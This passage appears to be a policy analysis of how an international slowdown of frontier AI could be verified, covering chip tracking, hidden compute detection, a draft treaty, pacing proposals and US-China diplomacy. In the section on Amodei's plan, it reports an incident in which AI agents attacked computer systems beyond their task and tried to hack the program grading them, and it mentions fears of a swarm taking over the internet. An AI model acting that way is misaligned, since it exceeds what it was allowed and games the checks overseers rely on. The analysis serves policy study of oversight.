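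Chip factories would be the easiest places to inspect because there are so few. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data center, and that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. China's own chip industry is growing, so inspectors would have to work there too.

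Chips already in use are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may not be. Epoch has identified the facilities that hold 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for large facilities.

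Data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, are reliably identifiable in satellite images, mainly by their cooling equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about 500 such sites worldwide, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. Smaller data centers are hard to tell from ordinary buildings.

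An inspector at a known data center has to distinguish forbidden training from permitted uses, such as answering customers' questions. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than those uses do, so inspectors could monitor the network traffic or require slow cables between chips. The owner could also log every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check the log. Some entries would look suspicious even without a rerun. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a large AI company claiming to have spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

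Researchers, technicians and suppliers may also reveal a breach, as a defector from the Soviet biological weapons program did. Inspectors with access to a finished model can test its abilities, though by then the training is over.

Some of these tools are routine elsewhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. The largest gap is in chips that securely report on their own use. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that chips able to resist secret tampering by a government would take two to five years to develop, and they saw little progress in the year after it appeared.

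| Tool | State of development |
|---|---|
| Satellites, sales records, inspectors, cameras, seals, informants | In use, mostly for other purposes |
| Finding hidden chips in electricity data | Tested on recorded data |
| Recognizing training from power use or network traffic | Research prototypes |
| Chips that securely report or limit their own use | Years away |
| Rerunning logged jobs at many data centers | Proposed |
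| A data center designed for full outside verification | Proposed |
| An international chip register and inspectorate | Proposed |

### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement to halt progress toward superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than developers were using for near-frontier models when the draft appeared. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need none. A stricter limit of 10²³ would apply to further training of existing models, because the public can already download many powerful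 ones.

Owners would have 120 days to place every cluster of more than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cluster within the limit poses little danger by itself. Governments would keep a register of the chips and update it every 90 days. Inspectors would monitor the declared facilities continuously, and if they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

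The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. The accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection needs the consent of every member of an executive council, which at first would consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. A permanent member of the Security Council can similarly block a complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention. Barring the accused country from voting would solve this problem if both governments agreed to the rule.

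A country accused of a breach would first have to answer questions within five days. The response could then escalate to sanctions, confiscation of chips, sabotage and, as a last resort, air strikes. All members would promise in advance not to retaliate against a proportionate strike. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but would have to surrender or disable its AI chips. It is hard to imagine a nuclear power doing that, or its rivals forcing it to. Scher and colleagues concede that a country with working chips could move quickly if it openly broke the agreement. If the members instead dismantled their chips and factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

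The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical. They acknowledge that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

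Progress in AI has made the research ban harder to verify. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were probably too weak to advance AI research much, so inspectors could let them run and watch only for new training. By November 2026, the evaluation nonprofit METR was attributing 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, as Tadepalli (2026) reports in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. A country might now break the research ban using models that the treaty lets it keep. To prevent that, inspectors would have to find out what those models are being used for.

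### Slowing automated research instead

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommended a more modest plan. It would let AI development continue but identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks, and treat them as thresholds. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move staff and chips to other work, such as serving customers, building applications or making AI safer. This is a form of pacing, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also favors. Under IFP's version, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

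Most of IFP's 23 recommendations are preparations. They include a consortium to prototype verification tools, a fully verifiable data center, better intelligence on foreign AI, and talks with China about joint guidelines and verification. Others would tighten export controls to lengthen the American lead.

A government would probably be easier to persuade to accept pacing than the draft treaty, because it would give up much less. But pacing is harder to verify. A company may use the same chips for customers in the morning and for research in the afternoon, and an inspector has to tell the two uses apart. An inspector wouldn't have to do this under a halt, because any unapproved training run above the limit is a breach whatever its purpose.

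Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips run and disclose the totals. In their example, pacing cuts the share of a company's computing spent on new capabilities research from 66 percent to 20 percent. They warn that a company could cheat the basic version, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent.

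A rough calculation shows how much a cheat might gain from such an error. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of research is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45. If labor stays the same, cutting research from 66 to 20 percent of a company's computing slows progress to 58 percent of its former speed. If auditors mistook 26 percent for 20, the cheat would advance about 13 percent faster than an honest rival, gaining roughly six weeks a year. That is far less than the one-to-three-year lead that Aschenbrenner considers decisive. But the gains would add up over several years, and they would be larger if the hidden chips also ran AI researchers.

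### How large a hidden project could be

Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. A government that gathered 100,000 of them in one place could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in four to five months. But the chips would draw at least 130 megawatts, and the site would be visible to satellites.

A cheat could avoid detection by satellite by spreading the chips over many small sites, each training a copy of the model and periodically exchanging updates with the others. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether electricity data would reveal such sites in the United States. Sixteen H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 homes. They run day and night, whereas most businesses use less power when they are closed. A site with its own meter would therefore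 be easy to notice. The Canadian utility BC Hydro used electricity data to find cannabis growers stealing power at sites of about this size, and reduced the theft by more than 80 percent.

A more careful cheat would hide the chips behind the meter of a large business, so inspectors would have to visit buildings. Parshall calculates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 20,000 H100s two years. The table below scales this down to smaller runs and assumes that the chips sit in groups of 16. The last column gives the share of possible hosts that inspectors would have to visit at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one group.

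| Training run | H100s needed for two years | Groups of 16 | Hosts to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 20,000 | 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2,000 | 125 | 2.4% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 200 | 13 | 21% |

The largest project is the easiest to discover, because inspectors need to find only one of its 1,250 groups. About 943,000 American commercial buildings use as much power as one group, and only the larger of these could hide one, so the middle row corresponds to at most about 22,000 visits. Parshall finds the work comparable in many scenarios to the roughly 30,000 inspections the US workplace safety agency makes each year. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, just large enough to break the draft treaty, would need only one or two groups, so random visits would be nearly useless for finding it.

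These figures apply to a private group hiding from its own government. A cheating government would control the electricity data and could warn the sites. It could also generate its own power, perhaps with reactors like those on aircraft carriers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that even 100,000 H100s could operate underwater, though this would probably be much harder than other ways of cheating.

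Foreign inspectors would also make far fewer visits. If 1,250 groups were among 943,000 buildings, 20 random challenge inspections would have less than a 3 percent chance of finding even one. Inspectors would need informants, intercepted messages or purchase records to know where to look. Scher and colleagues consider such sources useful but do not estimate how likely the sources are to expose a secret government project.

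They do set deadlines for finding clusters of each size, which roughly match the time that a cluster needs to complete a banned run:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The deadlines assume that governments cooperate. Parshall also aims for discovery within two years, because a longer secret run would be overtaken by one started later with better chips and methods. The two-year limit assumes that a treaty has slowed growth in algorithmic efficiency to 50 percent a year. If efficiency kept tripling every year and chips kept improving at their present rate, the longest worthwhile run would last less than nine months. A violator would then need nearly three times as many chips, but inspectors would have only about a third as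 long to find them before the run finished.

### Better algorithms and smaller training runs

The main technical objection to limits on computing is that developers keep learning to get more capability from less of it. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models and that the company had recommended 10²⁵ since June.

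Five thousand H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in eight to ten months while drawing about 8 megawatts, which satellites might miss. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, concluded that the disclosure was bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying computing. The user Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covers only most of the models, so the largest may have used more. But if a treaty had frozen AI at the level of 2025, even a secret copy of one of the smaller models would put a country well ahead.

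The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundredth of 10²⁶, so it leaves some room for better algorithms. How long that room lasts depends on how fast they improve:

| Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given capability | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP can do the work of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11 years |
| 3-fold | 4 years |
| 13-fold | Less than 2 years |

Parshall assumes the first rate under a treaty that restricts research, and Scher and colleagues cite the second as the historical trend. The third is Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate of how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling. It is an extreme case because it measures the price of running finished models, which also falls when chips get cheaper. The draft's most intrusive provision, the ban on research, may therefore determine whether its training limit lasts a decade or a few years.

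Small hidden projects may benefit less from this trend than large ones. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements save a lot of computing in large runs but little in small ones. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, a rival would need more computing to match Claude, unless it stole Anthropic's methods.

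Copying an existing model is also much cheaper than moving ahead of everyone else. At 2025 prices, 5,000 H100s cost about $160 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of that presumably paid for serving customers, but experiments also need a great deal of computing. Tadepalli argues that, after accounting for growth in research computing, AI explains less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If he is right, a limit on all research computing would slow progress even where a limit on single training runs did not, and a small hidden cluster would struggle to outpace the industry.

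Negotiators could also limit the model itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Laboratories would commit not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. They could not get around such a limit by using a more efficient algorithm. But as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Inspectors also cannot measure the loss of a model they don't know about.

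### Evaluators inside companies

Outside evaluators working inside a company can see much that satellites can't. Anthropic announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that it would give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. In October, it gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

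METR's November report on Anthropic, which drew on internal data, shows why this access matters. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers speed up.

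Monitoring and secrecy would conflict more between rival states. A company that withholds such evidence from the public would hardly show it to an auditor from a rival government. METR also works at Anthropic with the company's consent, whereas a treaty would have to give auditors the right to stay even if the host wanted them to leave. The United States stations two government inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, but they work for the same government that licenses the plant.

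The INF Treaty's inspectors are a closer precedent. They could weigh large vehicles leaving a missile plant, and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the plant. Auditors at an AI company could have a similarly narrow task, such as checking what share of its computing goes to research. The draft treaty already forbids inspectors to take away data or storage devices. Narrow audits would suit pacing better than they would suit a ban on research, because counting the hours that chips spend on research reveals less than reading the research.

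Embedded auditors would see only the organizations that admit them, and a secret project would not let them in. They might still notice signs of such a project, such as leading researchers leaving without explanation or chips disappearing from the register.

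## What governments and companies have done so far

What governments and companies have done is the main evidence of whether a government would rather stop racing, since an inspector can count its chips but can't tell what it would prefer.

An act is evidence that a government wants restraint only if a government that wants restraint is more likely to take it than one that doesn't. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a government would join a mutual slowdown and keep to it. The probabilities in the middle columns are invented for illustration.

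| Act | Chance that a willing government does it | Chance that an unwilling one does it | New estimate that the government is willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a declaration about AI risks | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Admits foreign inspectors to its data centers | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| Refuses foreign inspectors | 60% | 95% | 39% |

Nearly every government would sign a declaration, so a signature is little evidence that a government will comply. Admitting inspectors is much stronger evidence because governments have more reason to avoid it, especially if they plan to cheat. Refusing inspectors is weaker evidence of a plan to cheat, since even a government willing to comply may fear what else they would learn.

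### From Bletchley to "winning the race"

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both signed, but the declaration set no limits, so they gave up almost nothing by signing.

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

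American policy changed in January 2025, when President Trump took office and rescinded Biden's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information. The next month, China signed the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, but the United States declined to. In July, the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". Three days later, China responded with a plan for global AI governance and a proposal for a world AI cooperation organization, which also required little sacrifice from China.

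Some American officials have claimed, in the terms of the one-round models, that second place is worse than the risk of an accident. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on military AI: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Vice President JD Vance warned that an American pause could leave the country "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

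These statements are imperfect evidence of what the officials believe, because talk of a race is also useful in domestic politics. Arbel and Tokson give examples from a campaign to stop American states from regulating AI, where lobbyists argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China. A company that dislikes regulation has a reason to say this whatever it thinks about superintelligence.

### Chips and copied models

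The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. When it blocked another Nvidia chip in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge. The US government presumably accepts such losses because it thinks a lead in AI is worth having.

The US government has not always acted as though the lead were decisive. It allowed sales of the blocked chip again within months, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a much better one, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue. A government certain that a lead of months would settle the balance of power would be unlikely to sell its rival better chips for a share of the revenue. Supporters also argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips, which suggests that they too put another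 goal, a domestic chip industry, ahead of the fastest possible progress in AI.

The United States restricted chip exports further just before Trump and Xi met in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On a call with American officials, China's vice premier, He Lifeng, had already expressed serious concern about recent economic restrictions, according to a headline in Yicai's *2026中美政党对话举行* (2026).

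The two countries also dispute distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Arbel and Tokson report that campaigns Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had defended the practice in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

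Distillation shows that the US and Chinese governments disagree about what counts as fair competition, as Washington and Moscow once disagreed about détente. It can violate a company's terms of service, but no treaty forbids it, so it isn't evidence that China would cheat on a treaty. An agreement on pacing AI development would have to settle whether copying a rival's model this way counts as development.

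### Calls to slow down from inside the companies

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years. It called for leading laboratories to slow down or pause together, provided each could verify that the others were doing the same. It argued that a laboratory that stopped alone would achieve much less.

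A month later, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Signing required little sacrifice from them, because they asked for the ability to slow down without promising to use it.

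Even so, the statement may have been useful. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A public list of names can provide some of the assurance that a stag hunt requires. But the best-known signers all work for American companies, so the list gave much less assurance about China.

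#### Amodei's plan

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems they had not been asked to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

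Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. Now, he argues, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
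- Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified.

Anthropic promised to take the first step, embedding evaluators, on its own. A company that does this gives up some secrecy, and outsiders can see whether the evaluators are there and what they publish. But it does not slow the company down. The steps that would do so depend on other companies or governments, as one would expect from a player in a stag hunt.

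They also fit a player that wants only its rivals to slow down, which is how some critics had read Anthropic's June proposal. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, points out that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a public share offering three days before calling for a pause, and released two new models five days after. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, accused the company of using fears about AI to suppress cheaper open-source competitors. OpenAI maintained that elected governments, not any single company, should decide the pace of AI.

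The new releases do little to show whether a company sincerely wants a joint slowdown. In a stag hunt, a company that does want one still does best to keep racing until the others agree, so a sincere company and a cynical one would both have released the models. The share sale is harder to interpret, because a reputation for safety may attract investors, but a binding slowdown would cut the growth they are paying for.

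The September plan got some response. By the end of the month, Trump and six companies (Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) had signed a voluntary accord on AI safety, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules. The White House was considering making it binding, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced that it would also take in outside assessors, so the other leading American laboratory has now matched part of Amodei's first step.

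No comparable agreement on speed followed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He said Anthropic had begun to follow the framework voluntarily. He also called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build it first.

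Amodei offers China little. He supports coordination on safety but wants to keep the export controls, and he says that pacing could preserve the American lead. To Beijing, that looks like a request to stay in second place without compensation. In the bargain that Stafford and Trager modeled, the leader shares its earlier discoveries to make second place acceptable, and Aschenbrenner would offer China a share of the benefits. Amodei's third step would probably have to include a similar concession for China to accept it.

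### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and are expected to meet again in Miami in December. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) judged that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "remain promising". American commentators were more guarded before the September meeting. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries were not ready to slow down but had plenty to talk about. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, thought only narrower cooperation was likely.

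#### The September agreement

Chinese and US officials discussed AI during trade talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A few days later, after Xi's state visit, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

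CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the US and Chinese governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but it found no major breakthrough. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy observed in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the leaders finished their meetings without a formal AI agreement.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aims on November 10, saying he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, however, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

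The incident channel could reduce the danger of one state misreading another's AI accident. In *Beyond the AI Race*, written at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao warns that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack, and that the speed of AI would leave little time to find out which it was. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, for example, a prompt message from Washington might prevent retaliation.

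Accident reports could also persuade a government that doubts the danger to consider a pause. A state that wants restraint therefore has a reason to report its accidents, while one that wants to keep racing has a reason to hide them.

Whether the channel works will depend on details that neither government has published. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A state also would not know when the other side had withheld a warning, and having a line does not guarantee that the other side will answer. The Pentagon said China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

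In October, the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) called for firmer rules in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It suggested that the November round of China-US AI talks define a "major risk", then settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side fails to report. It also wanted more countries to have a say. The account belongs to China's state broadcaster and often signals official thinking, but its suggestions are not a formal proposal. If Beijing did propose them, they would be harder to dismiss as talk, because a reporting duty with consequences would bind China too.

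#### The November round and the military pledge

It is unclear whether the planned round took place, and no results are publicly known. On November 24, Gilad Abiri's article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the next round as due that month. It proposed that the dialogue turn next to what developers must do before releasing a system. The summit in Shenzhen was a meeting of leaders and did not replace the technical talks.

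The summit's best-known result was an agreement on military AI. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes his remarks more fully. He said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that the pledge had nothing to do with competition.

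If Bessent's account is right, the pledge goes further than the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. Outsiders would struggle to check it, because the evidence that a person approved a strike is held within the attacker's chain of command. An officer who approves a computer's recommendation in two seconds might satisfy the wording. The pledge also leaves both countries free to develop AI as fast as they like.

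According to BigGo Finance, Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it and agreed on "minimum guardrails". They held hands and hugged briefly, but disputes over AI chips remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### Declarations without the two leading powers

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

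Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He cannot force them to do it. Such a framework cannot replace an agreement between the United States and China, but it might be useful later if the two reached one and wanted other countries to join.

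| Step | Cost to those who took it | Can outsiders check it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Almost none | There is little to check | Both powers signed |
| US chip controls, since 2022 | Billions in lost sales | Partly, through sales records | Chinese protests and a push for self-sufficiency |
| Staff statement, July 2026 | Little | Yes, the names are public | Amodei's plan built on it |
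| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Some secrecy | Yes, in large part | OpenAI took a similar step |
| White House accord, September | Little so far | Depends on the audits | Six companies signed |
| US-China incident channel | Little so far | Only the alerts that are sent | Both governments agreed to it |
| Pledge on military decisions, November | Little | Barely | Mutual, by Bessent's account |
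| Paris Call, November | Little | Depends on the tests | Neither power signed |
| UN appeal, November | None | There is nothing to check yet | None so far |

The US chip controls are the most costly measure in the table, and their purpose is to keep the United States ahead. The restraint that is easiest to verify comes only from American companies. The two governments have so far agreed only to measures that require little of either.

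The United States and China make more demanding bargains on trade than on AI. They have agreed to negotiate tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and have extended their trade truce until January 10, 2027. A tariff cut costs a government revenue and angers protected industries, but the other side can check it at the border and reverse its own cut if necessary. Since the two governments can bargain over trade, the lack of a similar exchange on AI may reflect weaker interest in slowing AI, or the difficulty of checking what happens inside a data center.

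### Which game the conduct fits

Most of these acts are consistent with several games:

| Act | In a prisoner's dilemma | In a stag hunt | In a deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting chip exports | Weakens a rival that will race anyway | Protects a state that doubts its rival's restraint | Helps win a race the state prefers to a pause |
| Agreeing to talks and an incident channel | Avoids accidental war while the race goes on | Begins to build assurance | Avoids accidental war while the race goes on |
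| Calling for a joint slowdown | Tempts others to stop first | Tells others that restraint would be matched | Delays competitors |
| Promising to win | States the dominant strategy | Reflects pessimism about the rival | States the preferred outcome |

Promises to win would fit Chicken too, since a government could announce that it will never slow down in the hope that its rival will accept second place. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails is also hard to classify. It would fit Deadlock if he would refuse even guardrails that bound China equally, but he may only have meant that he would not add them to American companies alone.

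Neither government is publicly known to have offered to limit frontier development on condition that the other side do the same and accept inspection. Such an offer would help show which game the states are in. A state in a stag hunt would want it to succeed, one in a prisoner's dilemma might accept it if the penalties for cheating were large enough, and one in a deadlock would refuse it on any terms. A refusal would not prove deadlock, however, because a government might object to the inspectors and not to the limit.

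In 2025 and 2026, the conduct of both governments has been most consistent with wanting to be ahead, believing that some accidents would hurt both, and being less sure than Aschenbrenner that second place would be fatal. The American chip sales are the best evidence for the last point, though Washington has since become stricter. If AI keeps speeding up as Amodei describes, both governments could come to see the stakes as higher or lower within months.

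### The case against calling it a race

Arbel and Tokson, both American law professors, argue that "race" is the wrong word for AI competition because countries can keep accumulating capabilities endlessly, with no finish line like the first Moon landing. A country could win for good only by using its lead to conquer or permanently disable its rival, which they say is not what voters imagine when politicians promise to win.

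They also argue that a leader's advantage spreads to its rivals. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. It kept the methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek matched it four months later with R1. Companies also copy rivals through published papers, hired researchers, distillation and theft, so a leader that speeds up may speed up its competitors too.

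Finally, they warn that the idea of a race can create one, because each government treats the other's investment as proof of hostile intent and invests more. This is the security dilemma that Jervis described.

The argument about leaks is a good reason to doubt that a lead would last, and it makes slowing down look like a smaller sacrifice. If Chinese laboratories advance partly by copying American ones, an American slowdown would slow them as well. How much they depend on copying is disputed. Reuters quotes one American official who says Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. Arbel and Tokson note that o1 moved the contest toward algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate.

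Their examples do not refute Aschenbrenner. He thinks a lead of months could be enough during a fast intelligence explosion, and DeepSeek took four months to match o1. Arbel and Tokson reply that technological progress usually meets diminishing returns, and that chips and electricity would hold back even an AI that could improve itself. They may be right, but the history of how quickly weapons and software spread cannot settle a forecast about AI. They concede that some leads have lasted for decades, such as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines.

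States or firms are in a race, in the sense used here, if they speed up because they fear falling behind, even if there is no finish line. Arbel and Tokson describe this themselves in their account of the security dilemma. Their criticism is stronger against the belief that one side will win and end the competition. In the models, giving up that belief reduces the winner's advantage, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

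### What China wants

A third view is that the two countries compete but may not want the same thing. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about spreading AI through industry, public services and consumer products. Its targets for adoption of AI agents and smart devices are more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. One would expect a government racing to build superintelligence first to set goals for the most advanced models instead.

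Chinese companies have stated more ambitious goals than the government has. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the company's ultimate goal was superintelligence. The government's emphasis on applications may also reflect a shortage of advanced chips, since a country that cannot win a race to the frontier has good reason to compete on something else, even if it would rather race.

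Chinese scholars often reject the language of a race. Xiao argues that it obscures how much the two countries' researchers and supply chains depend on each other, encourages speed over safety, and makes even precautions look hostile. She doubts that a grand bargain is realistic and recommends small steps, such as comparing safety tests, agreeing on terms, rehearsing responses to AI accidents and exploring a way to communicate about incidents. The September agreement includes some of these steps.

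Fudan's analysis is more suspicious. It questions Anthropic's motives and argues that a laboratory could claim to have stopped while secretly continuing to train, that AI would change several times during the negotiations, and that no pause could cover thousands of startups and open-source developers. It also notes that American companies are moving AI onto classified military networks, where foreigners could not inspect it. Dodge and Hochberg suspect that China would use AI arms control to slow America while it cheated. The Fudan analysis reports a similar suspicion about Anthropic and its competitors. Inspection could reduce each side's doubts about cheating, as is characteristic of a stag hunt, but both sides would have the same doubts if their suspicions were correct.

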